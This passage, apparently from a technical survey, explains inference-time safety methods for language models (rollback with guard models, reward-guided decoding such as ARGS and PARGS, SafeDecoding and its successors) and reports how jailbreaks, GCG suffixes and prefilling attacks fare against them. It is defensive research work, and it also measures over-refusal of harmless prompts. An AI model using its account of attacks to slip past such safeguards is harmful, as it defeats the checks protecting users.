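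Most later methods also go back, but they use a different judge. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a guard model, a separate network trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The system keeps the newest 40 tokens in a buffer, hidden from the user, and checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags the text, the system deletes the buffer, restores the key-value cache to its earlier state and rewrites the passage, up to five times. It builds no tree and keeps no record of scores, so the checks are the only extra computation for a safe answer.

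In CARE's experiments, going back achieved little when the model then sampled again from the same probabilities. On BeaverTails, a set of safety test questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses 12.3% of the time without intervention and 10.1% with this plain resampling. The rate fell to 4.5% when the model had to fill the emptied buffer with a self-criticism starting "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". That text stays in the prefix, so the answer continues from an apology. Quality dropped modestly, with the share of comparisons won against GPT-4o's answers falling from 58.3% with plain resampling to 56.0%.

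Rollback also made logit corrections less damaging. Hu and colleagues subtracted the logits of an uncensored model given an unsafe prompt, a contrast like ROSE's. When they applied this correction to every token at full strength, 6.6% of responses were still harmful and the win rate fell to almost zero. Applying it only after a rollback reduced harmful responses to 4.6%, with a win rate of 49.6%.

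How far the system goes back matters more than how often it retries. With a 20-token buffer, the harmful rate levelled off at around 4.5%, even with up to 28 retries. With one retry and a buffer of up to 60 tokens, the rate fell to about 1%. A longer buffer removes more of the text that led to the harmful passage and leaves room for a longer self-criticism.

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) instead used the content to decide how far back to go. Their guard model checks the text at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, and the system deletes and resamples any claim that fails. On jailbreak prompts, this gave safer answers than picking the safest of ten complete ones, and took much less time. Kang, Chen and Li assume that one unsafe claim makes the whole answer unsafe, which rules out an answer that states a dangerous myth in order to correct it.

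Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that, under this assumption, the loop reproduces the base model's distribution over answers, restricted to those the guard model accepts. This does not seem to hold for a system that goes back only one claim. Suppose two safe openings, A and B, are equally likely, and A leads to an unsafe second claim 90% of the time while B never does. A should therefore begin about 9% of acceptable answers. But the system has already accepted the opening when it generates the second claim, and it resamples only that claim until one passes, so A begins half of its answers. RAIN is better suited to this case, because unsafe drafts further on would lower the value of the opening.

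*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) keeps a tree search like RAIN's but takes the score from a weaker language model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-evaluation but drops the explicit question and the rollback. At a random 20% of steps, the system appends "Note that this is" to the draft and uses a copy of the model, lightly trained for this purpose, to measure the probability of the continuation "illegal and unethical". If the probability is high enough, the system stops and returns a fixed refusal. Across seven jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method blocked 95.1% of attacks, compared with 80.1% for a defence that asks the model directly to assess its own response. Even the direct question therefore worked far better on this newer 7B model than RAIN's results at 7B would suggest.

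Other methods train the model to go back by itself, which gives up the advantage of unchanged weights. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model learns to emit a reset marker and start the answer again, at most once. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to replace only the offending passage, so that one insult in pages of working code does not mean discarding the whole answer, but the model must copy out the bad passage before replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copying with a command that gives the number of tokens to delete, and uses a critic model's verdicts as the training reward.

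In one of Sel and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, the attack success rate was 24% for the original model and 1% for the trained one. Blocking the rollback command raised the trained model's rate to 18%, so most of the protection came from going back. A critic with 82% accuracy, about as good as LLaMA 30B's self-evaluation, still produced models with attack success rates of 2% to 4%. The researchers also ran an adaptive test, which RAIN lacks, using GCG strings optimised to suppress the rollback command as well. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, stayed at 4.7%.

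## ARGS and its successors: a reward model scores each token

RAIN relies on the base model to recognise harm in its own drafts, which small models often can't do. A separately trained reward model can guide a base model that judges badly. At every step, *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) runs a reward model on each candidate token and adds the result to the base model's own score.

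### How ARGS picks a token

At each step, the system does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the text so far, $x$, and keeps the $k$ most probable next tokens.
2. It appends each of these candidates to $x$ and runs the reward model on each of the $k$ extended texts.
3. It multiplies each reward by the guidance strength $\lambda$ and adds the base model's log-probability for that token.
4. It picks the token with the highest total, or samples from the softmax of the totals.

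The score of a candidate $v$ is therefore

$$\log p(v\mid x)+\lambda\, r([x,v])$$

This is the general correction, with the reward of the extended prefix as the alignment score. In the earlier example, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. With $k=2$, the system discards "Well". If the reward model gives "Sure" −0.4 and "Sorry" 0.5, the totals at $\lambda=1.5$ are 1.4 and 1.75, so the system picks "Sorry".

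The reward model learns from pairs of complete answers to the same prompt. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. A gap of 1 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

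Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF). They trained LLaMA 7B on the preferred answers to make the base model, then trained a reward model starting from the base model. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 74.58% of validation pairs. With $k=10$ and $\lambda=1.5$, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy search.

That percentage is hard to interpret, partly because the reward model that computed it had also guided the generation. The percentage also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which is arbitrary. The training loss depends only on gaps between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change the percentage but leave the model equally accurate.

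GPT-4 provided a more independent judgment on 300 prompts. It rated the ARGS answer at least as good as the greedy one 64.33% of the time, but only 54.33% of the time against top-k sampling and 55.33% against top-p sampling. These rates count ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the standard error with 300 prompts is about three points. The results therefore show an advantage over greedy search but not over ordinary sampling. In one published example, greedy search produced the same question three times, about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect, while ARGS produced a plan for a Christmas light show. Some of the gain may come from breaking up repetition, which sampling also does.

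A second test used smaller models from the OPT family and a dataset of preferences from Reddit. ARGS achieved an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and 5.65 for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The reward model that guided ARGS also calculated these rewards. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as PPO in 72.33% of comparisons.

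ARGS is still a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it with $k=25$, at strength 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on tests of harmful requests and false refusals. The best strength depends on the reward model's scale. In the original experiments, even the average reward began to fall when the strength was too high.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

Deng and Raffel (2023) had already used nearly the same formula in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD). They added a multiple of the reward to the logits of the top $k$ tokens and sampled from the result. They paid more attention to how the reward model processes the text.

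Their reward model is one-directional, so its internal representation of a token depends only on the tokens before it. It can therefore use a key-value cache, as the base model does, and process only the new candidate. In a bidirectional model, a new token changes the representation of every earlier one, so the system has to process the whole text again for each candidate. For a 100-token answer with $k=20$, ignoring the prompt, a bidirectional model would process about 101,000 tokens, while a one-directional model would process 2,000. ARGS can save the same work if its reward model is one-directional, and Khanov and colleagues assume this in their analysis of its running time.

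A more important difference is the training. Deng and Raffel used texts with a numerical label $\hat r$ between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity rating, and trained the model to predict that label from every prefix of the text:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's prediction after $t$ tokens and $l$ is the length of the text. The factor $t$ gives later prefixes more weight, so in a 20-token comment the last prediction counts twenty times as much as the first. Squared error is minimised by predicting the average, so the ideal score for a prefix is roughly the average label of the training texts that begin with it. The prefix scorer of Mudgal and colleagues is similar, but its average is taken over the base model's own continuations.

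In the main test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, guided by a reward model based on the smallest GPT-2. Deng and Raffel scored the continuations with Perspective API and rescored all the competing methods with the same version. RAD had the lowest average maximum toxicity of any method, including several that retrain the language model. But the reward model was trained on two million comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, so the reward model and Perspective may share some errors. The same small reward model also reduced toxicity in LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters, where it added only about 3% to the computation.

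### Why a prefix score can be arbitrary

ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. Rashid and colleagues proved that these partial-answer scores can take any value.

The proof starts from the training loss, which contains $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$, the rewards of two complete answers. One can write an answer's reward as a sum of contributions from its tokens, and a prefix's reward as the sum up to that point. Training constrains only the total, which gives one equation with $n$ unknowns for an answer of $n$ tokens. Infinitely many ways of dividing up the reward satisfy this equation, and all of them have the same training loss.

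Rashid and colleagues give an extreme case in which the whole reward falls on the last token:

$$r(x,y^{1:i})=\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } i=|y|\\ 0 & \text{if } i<|y|\end{cases}$$

Here $y^{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of the answer and $|y|$ is its length. This reward model ranks complete answers well, but when ARGS uses it partway through an answer, every candidate that does not finish the answer scores 0. Equal scores leave the probabilities unchanged, so until the final token, the system generates exactly what the base model would.

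In practice, the final token is the end marker, so the guidance could change only where an answer stops. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 0.1 at some step, and the answer would score 3 if it ended there. At strength 1, the correction multiplies this probability by $e^3\approx20$, and rescaling brings it to 0.69. The reward model would cut good answers short without improving them.

Another reward model with the same training loss could do worse than score prefixes at zero. It could give +5 to every prefix that starts with "Sure" and −5 to every prefix that starts with "Sorry", which would steer the base model towards harmful answers.

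The theorem shows that training can produce arbitrary scores for prefixes, but not that it usually does. A real reward model uses the same weights for prefixes and complete answers, and a prefix often looks like a short answer, so the prefix scores are probably better than arbitrary.

Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They left ten pairs whole and cut ten pairs each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising text in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, no better than chance. However, ten pairs per length are too few for a reliable estimate, and people may find unfinished summaries hard to compare.

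### Training the reward model on prefixes

The repair is to include prefixes in the training. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers of a pair to the same length $i$ and apply the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{1:i})-r(x,y_l^{1:i})\big)$$

The resulting method, PARGS, assumes that a prefix inherits the label of its full answer, because preference datasets contain no judgments of unfinished answers. If people rejected an answer because of a dangerous last sentence, PARGS also labels its harmless opening as rejected.

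With enough data, these errors average out, and a prefix's score reflects how well answers that begin with it tend to do. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$ equals the probability that an answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. For example, if answers that open with "Sorry" beat answers that open with "Sure" in 70% of pairs, "Sorry" scores $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ higher than "Sure".

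There are several weaknesses in this argument:

- **Little repetition.** Beyond the first few tokens, almost every prefix in a real dataset occurs only once, so the averaging depends on how well the network generalises from similar texts.
- **The wrong continuations.** The average covers answers in the dataset, while the base model may continue the same opening differently. Mudgal and colleagues avoid this by using the base model's own continuations, but then they need to retrain the scorer for each new base model.
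- **Limits of a single score.** If opening A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula forces A to beat C 84% of the time. Real win rates need not follow this pattern, and a more flexible network wouldn't help.

Even with a perfect prefix scorer, PARGS does not sample from the whole-answer solution $\pi^*$. Write $\pi_i$ for the distribution that solves the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence for texts of exactly $i$ tokens:

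$$\pi_i(y^{1:i}\mid x)\propto p(y^{1:i}\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y^{1:i})}$$

PARGS chooses token $i$ with probability proportional to $p(y^i\mid x,y^{1:i-1})\,e^{\lambda r(x,y^{1:i})}$. Dividing by $e^{\lambda r(x,y^{1:i-1})}$ changes nothing, because that factor is the same for every candidate. The base model's next-token probability is itself a ratio of two prefix probabilities, so

$$\pi(y^i\mid x,y^{1:i-1})\propto\frac{p(y^{1:i}\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y^{1:i})}}{p(y^{1:i-1}\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y^{1:i-1})}}\propto\frac{\pi_i(y^{1:i}\mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1}\mid x)}$$

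The fraction would be an exact next-token probability if both its parts came from one distribution, but $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i-1}$ solve different problems, one for texts of $i$ tokens and one for texts of $i-1$. At each step, PARGS treats the text as if it ended with the next token, so it ignores what later corrections could achieve. In the earlier example, token A always led to a reward of 0 and token B to +2 or −2 with equal chance. Answers starting with B beat those starting with A exactly half the time, so PARGS scores the two tokens equally, although the whole-answer solution favours B.

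Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on 100 samples per task, using a different reward model for the evaluation than for the guidance.

| Average reward | Summaries, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| Best of 10 answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

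Training on prefixes clearly helped on summaries. The improvement over ARGS was barely significant ($p=0.04$) on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and not significant ($p=0.46$) on dialogue. In a small blind comparison on UltraFeedback, human raters preferred PARGS to ARGS 9 times out of 20, with 10 ties.

The bottom row shows that, on the two tasks with 7B models, generating ten complete answers and keeping the best scored far higher than either token-level method. This comparison may favour best-of-10, which uses a reward model to select its answer and is then evaluated by one. Still, reward models are trained to rank complete answers, so best-of-10 avoids the prefix problem.

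### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

ARGS, RAD and PARGS all score $k$ candidates separately. GenARM, introduced in 2024, needs only one forward pass of the reward model per token because its reward model is itself a language model. Such an autoregressive reward model outputs a probability $\pi_r$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

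$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y^t\mid x,y^{1:t-1})$$

Training uses the ordinary loss on pairs of complete answers. During decoding, $\log\pi_r$ is the alignment score in the general correction.

This design removes much of the freedom behind the prefix theorem, although training still uses only complete answers. The token probabilities at each step must add up to 1, so the reward model cannot give every token a score of zero, because each token would then need a probability of 1. In principle, the rewards of all complete answers determine the probability of every prefix.

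The resulting scores still differ from the exact correction. With an exact fit, a token's probability under $\pi_r$ sums over all its possible completions, including excellent ones that the base model would almost never write. The exact correction weights each completion by its probability under the base model. GenARM can therefore raise a token's score because of a completion that the base model is unlikely to produce.

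In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) criticize how GenARM divides an answer's reward among its tokens. To make the total for a preferred answer high enough, training may raise the scores of neutral words such as "and" or "the", which dilutes the signal from the few words that mattered to people. Yet in their own comparison, on 300 HH-RLHF prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, GenARM did much better than ARGS, winning 67.5% of comparisons and losing 26.5%. It roughly matched DPO, which retrains the model, winning 49.6% and losing 45.1%.

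### Alignment-Aware Decoding

DPO training itself offers another way to obtain token scores. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, compare the model after preference training, $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$, with its predecessor, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, which had been trained only to imitate good answers. The alignment score is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

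$$A(v)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v\mid x)}$$

The formula for the exact correction shows why this could work. If preference training reached the whole-answer solution $\pi^*$, the new model's probability for token $v$ would be proportional to the old probability times $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, averaged over the old model's completions. Dividing the new probability by the old would then give this average up to a constant, which would take too much computation to calculate directly during decoding. Real DPO training only approximates $\pi^*$, and does so less accurately for rare tokens.

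Berdoz and colleagues argue that even perfectly trained models don't make full use of what they have learned. Training keeps the new model close to the old one, so an answer with a higher reward can remain less probable than another if it was much less probable before training. Their system therefore chooses the token with the highest $A(v)$, without favoring tokens that were probable under the old model. To prevent nonsense, it considers only tokens whose probability under $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ is at least a tenth of the top token's.

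| Token | Before preference training | After preference training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.840 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| "Sorry" | 0.155 | 0.35 | 2.26 |
| "Well" | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 |

In this invented example, greedy search on the retrained model still picks "Sure". The filter removes "Well", whose probability of 0.05 is below the cut-off of 0.06, and the method picks "Sorry". Without the filter, the method would pick "Well", because a small absolute increase in the probability of a rare token produces a large ratio.

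The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets, with a separate reward model judging the answers. Alignment-Aware Decoding won 60% to 99% of comparisons with greedy search on the same DPO model. It also beat two methods that take about as much computation. It won 59% to 95% of comparisons with the better of two sampled answers, and 52% to 89% of comparisons with emulated fine-tuning, which adds four times the same log-ratio to the old model's log-probabilities. The advantage over emulated fine-tuning was small in several cases, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from amplifying the ratio, as both methods do.

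The judge for HH-RLHF, where the method's win rates were among the lowest, agreed with human preferences on only 70.2% of held-out pairs. On all six datasets, the judge and the DPO model were also trained on the same preference data, so a high score partly reflects how well the method fits that data.

Alignment-Aware Decoding needs both the retrained model and its predecessor, so it does not replace retraining. It also takes two forward passes per token. But it can improve the next round of training. Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on 10% of a preference dataset, used their method to write new preferred answers, and retrained the model on those. The retrained model performed nearly as well as one trained on the full dataset and generated text at ordinary speed.

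### LLMdoctor: rewards for the tokens that matter

Before training the guiding model, Shen and colleagues try to identify which tokens made people prefer an answer. They call the base model the patient and the guiding model the doctor.

They run the patient on each answer in a preference dataset under two prompts, one asking for a helpful, accurate and polite response and the other for a less helpful one that leaves out critical information. For each token they take the absolute difference between its two log-probabilities, $\Delta_t$, and divide it by the average difference in that answer to get $\hat\Delta_t$. The token's reward is then

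$$r_t=\pm\,S_t\ \text{ if } S_t>\theta,\ \text{ otherwise } 0,\qquad S_t=\tanh(\hat\Delta_t/\tau)$$

The sign is positive in preferred answers and negative in rejected ones. The parameter $\tau$ controls the smoothing, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose three tokens have differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.7, which average 1. With $\tau=1$ and $\theta=0.5$, the third token gets a reward of 0.99 in a preferred answer and the other two get 0.

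The contrast between prompts resembles ROSE, but LLMdoctor uses it only to prepare training data. LLMdoctor also takes the absolute difference, so the reward doesn't reflect which prompt made a token more likely. A token that the unhelpful prompt made much more likely still gets a large positive reward if it appears in a preferred answer. The reward's sign comes entirely from the answer's label, so LLMdoctor relies on a version of the assumption behind PARGS, applied to single tokens instead of prefixes.

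The doctor then learns from these rewards. Its training objective assigns each prefix a quantity called flow, which depends on the rewards so far and on a learned estimate of the prefix's value. For every stretch of text within an answer, the doctor's probability of writing that stretch should equal the flow at its end divided by the flow at its start. A 100-token answer contains 5,050 such stretches, so it provides far more training signals than a single comparison of complete answers. If the doctor met this condition exactly for every stretch, its probability of producing an answer would be proportional to the answer's reward. This should keep its output varied instead of concentrated on the highest-scoring answer.

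During decoding, the system combines the two models' probabilities as GenARM does:

$$\pi(v)\propto p(v)^{\alpha}\,\pi_r(v)^{\beta}$$

A developer can train one doctor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then change their exponents from one request to the next.

On the same 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor to DPO in 57.8% of comparisons and preferred DPO in 35.8%. With each tie counted as half a win, LLMdoctor scored 61.0% against DPO, 62.1% against GenARM and 76.0% against ARGS. ARGS scored 26.2% against DPO, although it had beaten DPO in its own paper. That earlier comparison used different models and prompts, and its judge was the reward model that had guided ARGS.

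LLMdoctor's training objective seems to matter at least as much as its selection of important tokens. Removing the threshold that sets most token rewards to zero lowered its score against DPO from 61.0% to 56.6%. Removing the training objective's flow condition on stretches of text lowered the score to 53.2% and also made the output less varied.

Shen and colleagues also prove that earlier reward-guided methods have a performance limit. As the guidance strength grows toward infinity, the combined model always picks the guide's most probable token, so a large base model can end up imitating a small guide. The same limit applies to LLMdoctor, which uses the same decoding formula. At moderate strengths, the base model still contributes, and the proof does not rule out the combination outperforming both models.

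In the main test, the guides and the base model all came from LLaMA 7B, so it does not show whether a small guide can improve a larger model. A separate test used a 7B doctor to guide a 70B model from the Tulu 2 family. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of instruction following, the combination had a length-adjusted win rate of 82.5% against the original 7B model, compared with 82.0% for a 70B model retrained with DPO. The half-point difference is too small to show that either approach is better, but LLMdoctor required training only the 7B doctor.

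## SafeDecoding and its successors: a safer model corrects the probabilities

While LLMdoctor's guiding model has to learn which answers people prefer, a safety expert only has to learn to refuse harmful requests, which it can do from a few dozen examples. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used such an expert in *SafeDecoding* to defend chat models against jailbreaks. They found that during successful attacks, tokens that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the most probable, though far behind "Sure". A defence therefore only has to raise the probability of refusal tokens that already rank near the top.

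### Training the expert

Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories and had the base model answer each one twice. GPT-4 checked the answers, and they kept only the clear refusals, which left at most 72 examples. They then fine-tuned a copy of the base model on these refusals with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning took less than a minute.

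SafeDecoding trains its safer model on the base model's own refusals because training on public datasets changes the probabilities of opening tokens too much. The two models would then share few likely opening tokens, and SafeDecoding might have to choose among words that make no sense.

The expert is a poor assistant because it also refuses many harmless requests. On MT-Bench, which rates answers out of 10, the expert made from Vicuna 7B scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for Vicuna itself. To limit this loss of quality, SafeDecoding uses the expert only for the first two tokens of each answer.

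### The correction

For each of those tokens, the system does the following:

1. It runs both models on the text so far and ranks each model's tokens by probability.
2. It takes the top $k$ tokens from each list, where $k$ is the smallest number at which the two lists share at least $c$ tokens. The shared tokens are the candidates.
3. It gives each candidate $v$ the value $p_{\text{base}}(v)+\alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(v)-p_{\text{base}}(v)\big)$.
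4. It rescales these values and picks a token.

The default settings are $c=5$ and $\alpha=3$. The formula adds probabilities, whereas the general correction adds logits. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model's probabilities and $\alpha=1$ gives the expert's, so $\alpha=3$ moves each probability three times as far from the base model's value as the expert's is.

Here is an invented example with $c=2$, for a harmful request:

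| Token | Base model | Expert | Candidate? | Value at $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.05 | Yes | −1.25 |
| "Here" | 0.15 | 0.01 | No | |
| "Sorry" | 0.08 | 0.80 | Yes | 2.24 |
| "I" | 0.02 | 0.10 | No | |

The top two tokens are "Sure" and "Here" for the base model, and "Sorry" and "I" for the expert, so the lists share no tokens. At $k=3$ they share "Sure" and "Sorry", and the system picks "Sorry". The value for "Sure" is negative, so it cannot be a probability. Greedy search still works because it needs only the ranking, but random sampling requires another rule, such as a softmax over the values.

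Going past the expert's probabilities can also cause false refusals. Suppose that for a harmless question the base model gives "Here" 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the slightly overcautious expert gives them 0.55 and 0.35. Both models give "Here" the higher probability, so neither would start a refusal under greedy search. At $\alpha=3$, however, the values become 0.05 for "Here" and 0.95 for "Sorry", and the combined system starts a refusal.

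Xu and colleagues correct only the first two tokens, partly because earlier research on attacks had shown that a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces this weakness to safety training, which mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. Correcting every token would also make answers overcautious and slow. Correcting two adds only 3% to 7% to the average time per token.

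### How well SafeDecoding works

SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six jailbreaks on Vicuna from 40–100% to 0–9%. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, falling from 6.70 to 6.63, while Llama 2's fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

Xu and colleagues used a keyword judge to measure how often attacks succeeded, and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 (none) to 5. The results for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside a fictional scene, show that these success rates can be misleading.

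| 7B model | Attack success, before | After | Harm rating, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 0% | 3.62 | 1.08 |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 0% | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Falcon | 96% | 0% | 3.30 | 1.18 |
| Guanaco | 100% | 2% | 4.34 | 2.54 |
| Dolphin | 100% | 100% | 3.04 | 3.60 |

Guanaco's attack success rate fell to 2%, but its answers still contained considerable harmful material. The keyword judge counts any answer with a stock refusal phrase as a refusal, even if the model then does what the user asked. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in 31 of 250 responses (12%), though they call it rare.

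SafeDecoding did not protect Dolphin, an uncensored model, against this attack. The method adjusts only the first two tokens, so it works only if the base model tends to finish a refusal once it has started one.

The attackers in these tests did not try to get around SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues suggest randomly varying $\alpha$ and the number of corrected tokens to make such attacks harder, but leave this for future work.

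### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding: a small expert and a running check

Some systems let a user write the beginning of the model's answer. In a prefilling attack (unrelated to the prefill phase of generation), the attacker uses this to write a harmful opening. Correcting the next two tokens is then too late, so *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD; Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) continues the correction throughout the answer.

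The expert is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and corrects models with 7 to 13 billion. It was trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening, using the method from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A model this small takes little computation to train and run, but it is bad at most other tasks. When the correction's strength was fixed, a setting high enough to stop prefilling attacks also ruined the large model's answers to maths problems.

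SSD instead adjusts the correction according to how well the two models agree. It measures agreement through speculative sampling, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. In SSD, TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the system checks them against the combined distribution of both models. The match ratio is the share of the last seven tokens for which SSD accepted TinyLlama's draft. It is usually high on maths problems and low on harmful requests, especially near the start.

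The system starts in intersection mode and checks the ratio after every seven tokens:

- **Intersection mode**, for high agreement, uses the tokens that rank highly in both models, as SafeDecoding does. If none of the base model's very top tokens is among them, it uses the base model's own top ten. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.3 for Llama 2.
- **Union mode**, for low agreement, combines the top ten tokens of each model, so a refusal token stays available even if the base model ranks it very low. The strength is 0.8 for Llama 2.

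The threshold starts at 0.6. If the system accepts four of the first seven drafts, the ratio is 0.57 and it switches to union mode. Whenever the mode stays the same, the threshold falls by 0.1, because the two models agree more as the text they share grows longer. A switch resets it. (The paper's pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, but the main text and diagram agree on this version.)

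Wang and colleagues tested prefilling attacks on 330 harmful requests. The table below gives the attack success rates when the response already began with 20 harmful tokens. The last column is for a large model they retrained the same way as TinyLlama.

| Base model | No correction | SafeDecoding | SSD | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | |
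| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | | 5.9% | 1.5% |

SSD came close to retraining on two models and did better than retraining on Vicuna. Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 81.8% to 75.2% with SSD and to 10.3% with retraining. This score measures word overlap with a reference solution, so it does not show how many answers were correct.

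Llama 2 7B refused 20.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest without correction, 20.8% with SSD and 28.4% with SafeDecoding. This suggests that switching modes avoids much of SafeDecoding's overcaution.

SSD was weaker than SafeDecoding against ordinary jailbreaks on Vicuna. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, succeeded 18% of the time against SSD and 4% against SafeDecoding. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles. SafeDecoding avoids this mismatch because its expert is a copy of the base model. But SSD is faster than ordinary decoding, because the drafts save more time than the correction takes.

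### Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding: correct only when disagreement builds up

*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), which leaves most tokens uncorrected, whereas SSD corrects every token, though only weakly. NGSD uses self-evaluation to set the strength of each correction and the distance between the two models to decide when to apply it.

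Before the answer starts, the base model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 on four points: how dangerous the topic is (severity, $S$), how far the request seeks usable instructions, how far it tries to get around safety rules, and how specific its real-world target is. With $P_1$ and $P_2$ as the two highest of the last three ratings, the risk score is

$$r=\max\left(S,\ \frac{S}{2}+\frac{P_1+P_2}{4}\right)$$

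If the score $r$ is above 5, the system sets $\alpha=0.9$ for the whole answer; otherwise it sets $\alpha=0.1$. A prompt with a severity of 4 and ratings of 8, 9 and 1 on the other points scores 6.25 and gets the strong correction. If the severity is 0, the score cannot exceed 5, so the correction is always weak.

During generation, the system runs both models at every step and measures the distance between their probabilities:

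$$I(t)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v\left|p_{\text{base}}(v)-p_{\text{expert}}(v)\right|$$

This is 0 when the models agree completely and 1 when they have no likely tokens in common. For the table in the SafeDecoding example, it is about 0.8. The system adds the distances up in an accumulator that slowly leaks:

$$V\leftarrow\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\right)V+I(t)$$

When $V$ reaches a threshold, the system corrects the current token and resets $V$. Otherwise, it takes the base model's most probable token. The "neuron" in the title is this accumulator, which is separate from the language model and modelled on how a nerve cell builds up charge and fires.

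The following trace uses invented distances, a threshold of 0.75 and a reset to 0. With $\tau=5$, the accumulator keeps 80% of its value from one token to the next.

| Token | Distance $I(t)$ | Kept from before | $V$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | None |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | None |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.86 | Correct, reset to 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | None |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 | Correct, reset to 0 |

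Three moderate disagreements in a row trigger the correction at token 3, and a single large one triggers it at token 5. At a constant distance $I$, the accumulator levels off at $\tau I$, so with these settings a steady distance below 0.15 never triggers the correction.

The correction applies SafeDecoding's formula to the combined top tokens of both models. With the probabilities from the earlier example, $\alpha=0.9$ gives "Sorry" 0.73 and "Sure" 0.12, while $\alpha=0.1$ leaves "Sure" ahead at 0.64 to 0.15. If the base model wrongly rates a harmful prompt as low-risk, the accumulator can therefore trigger a correction too weak to put "Sorry" ahead of "Sure".

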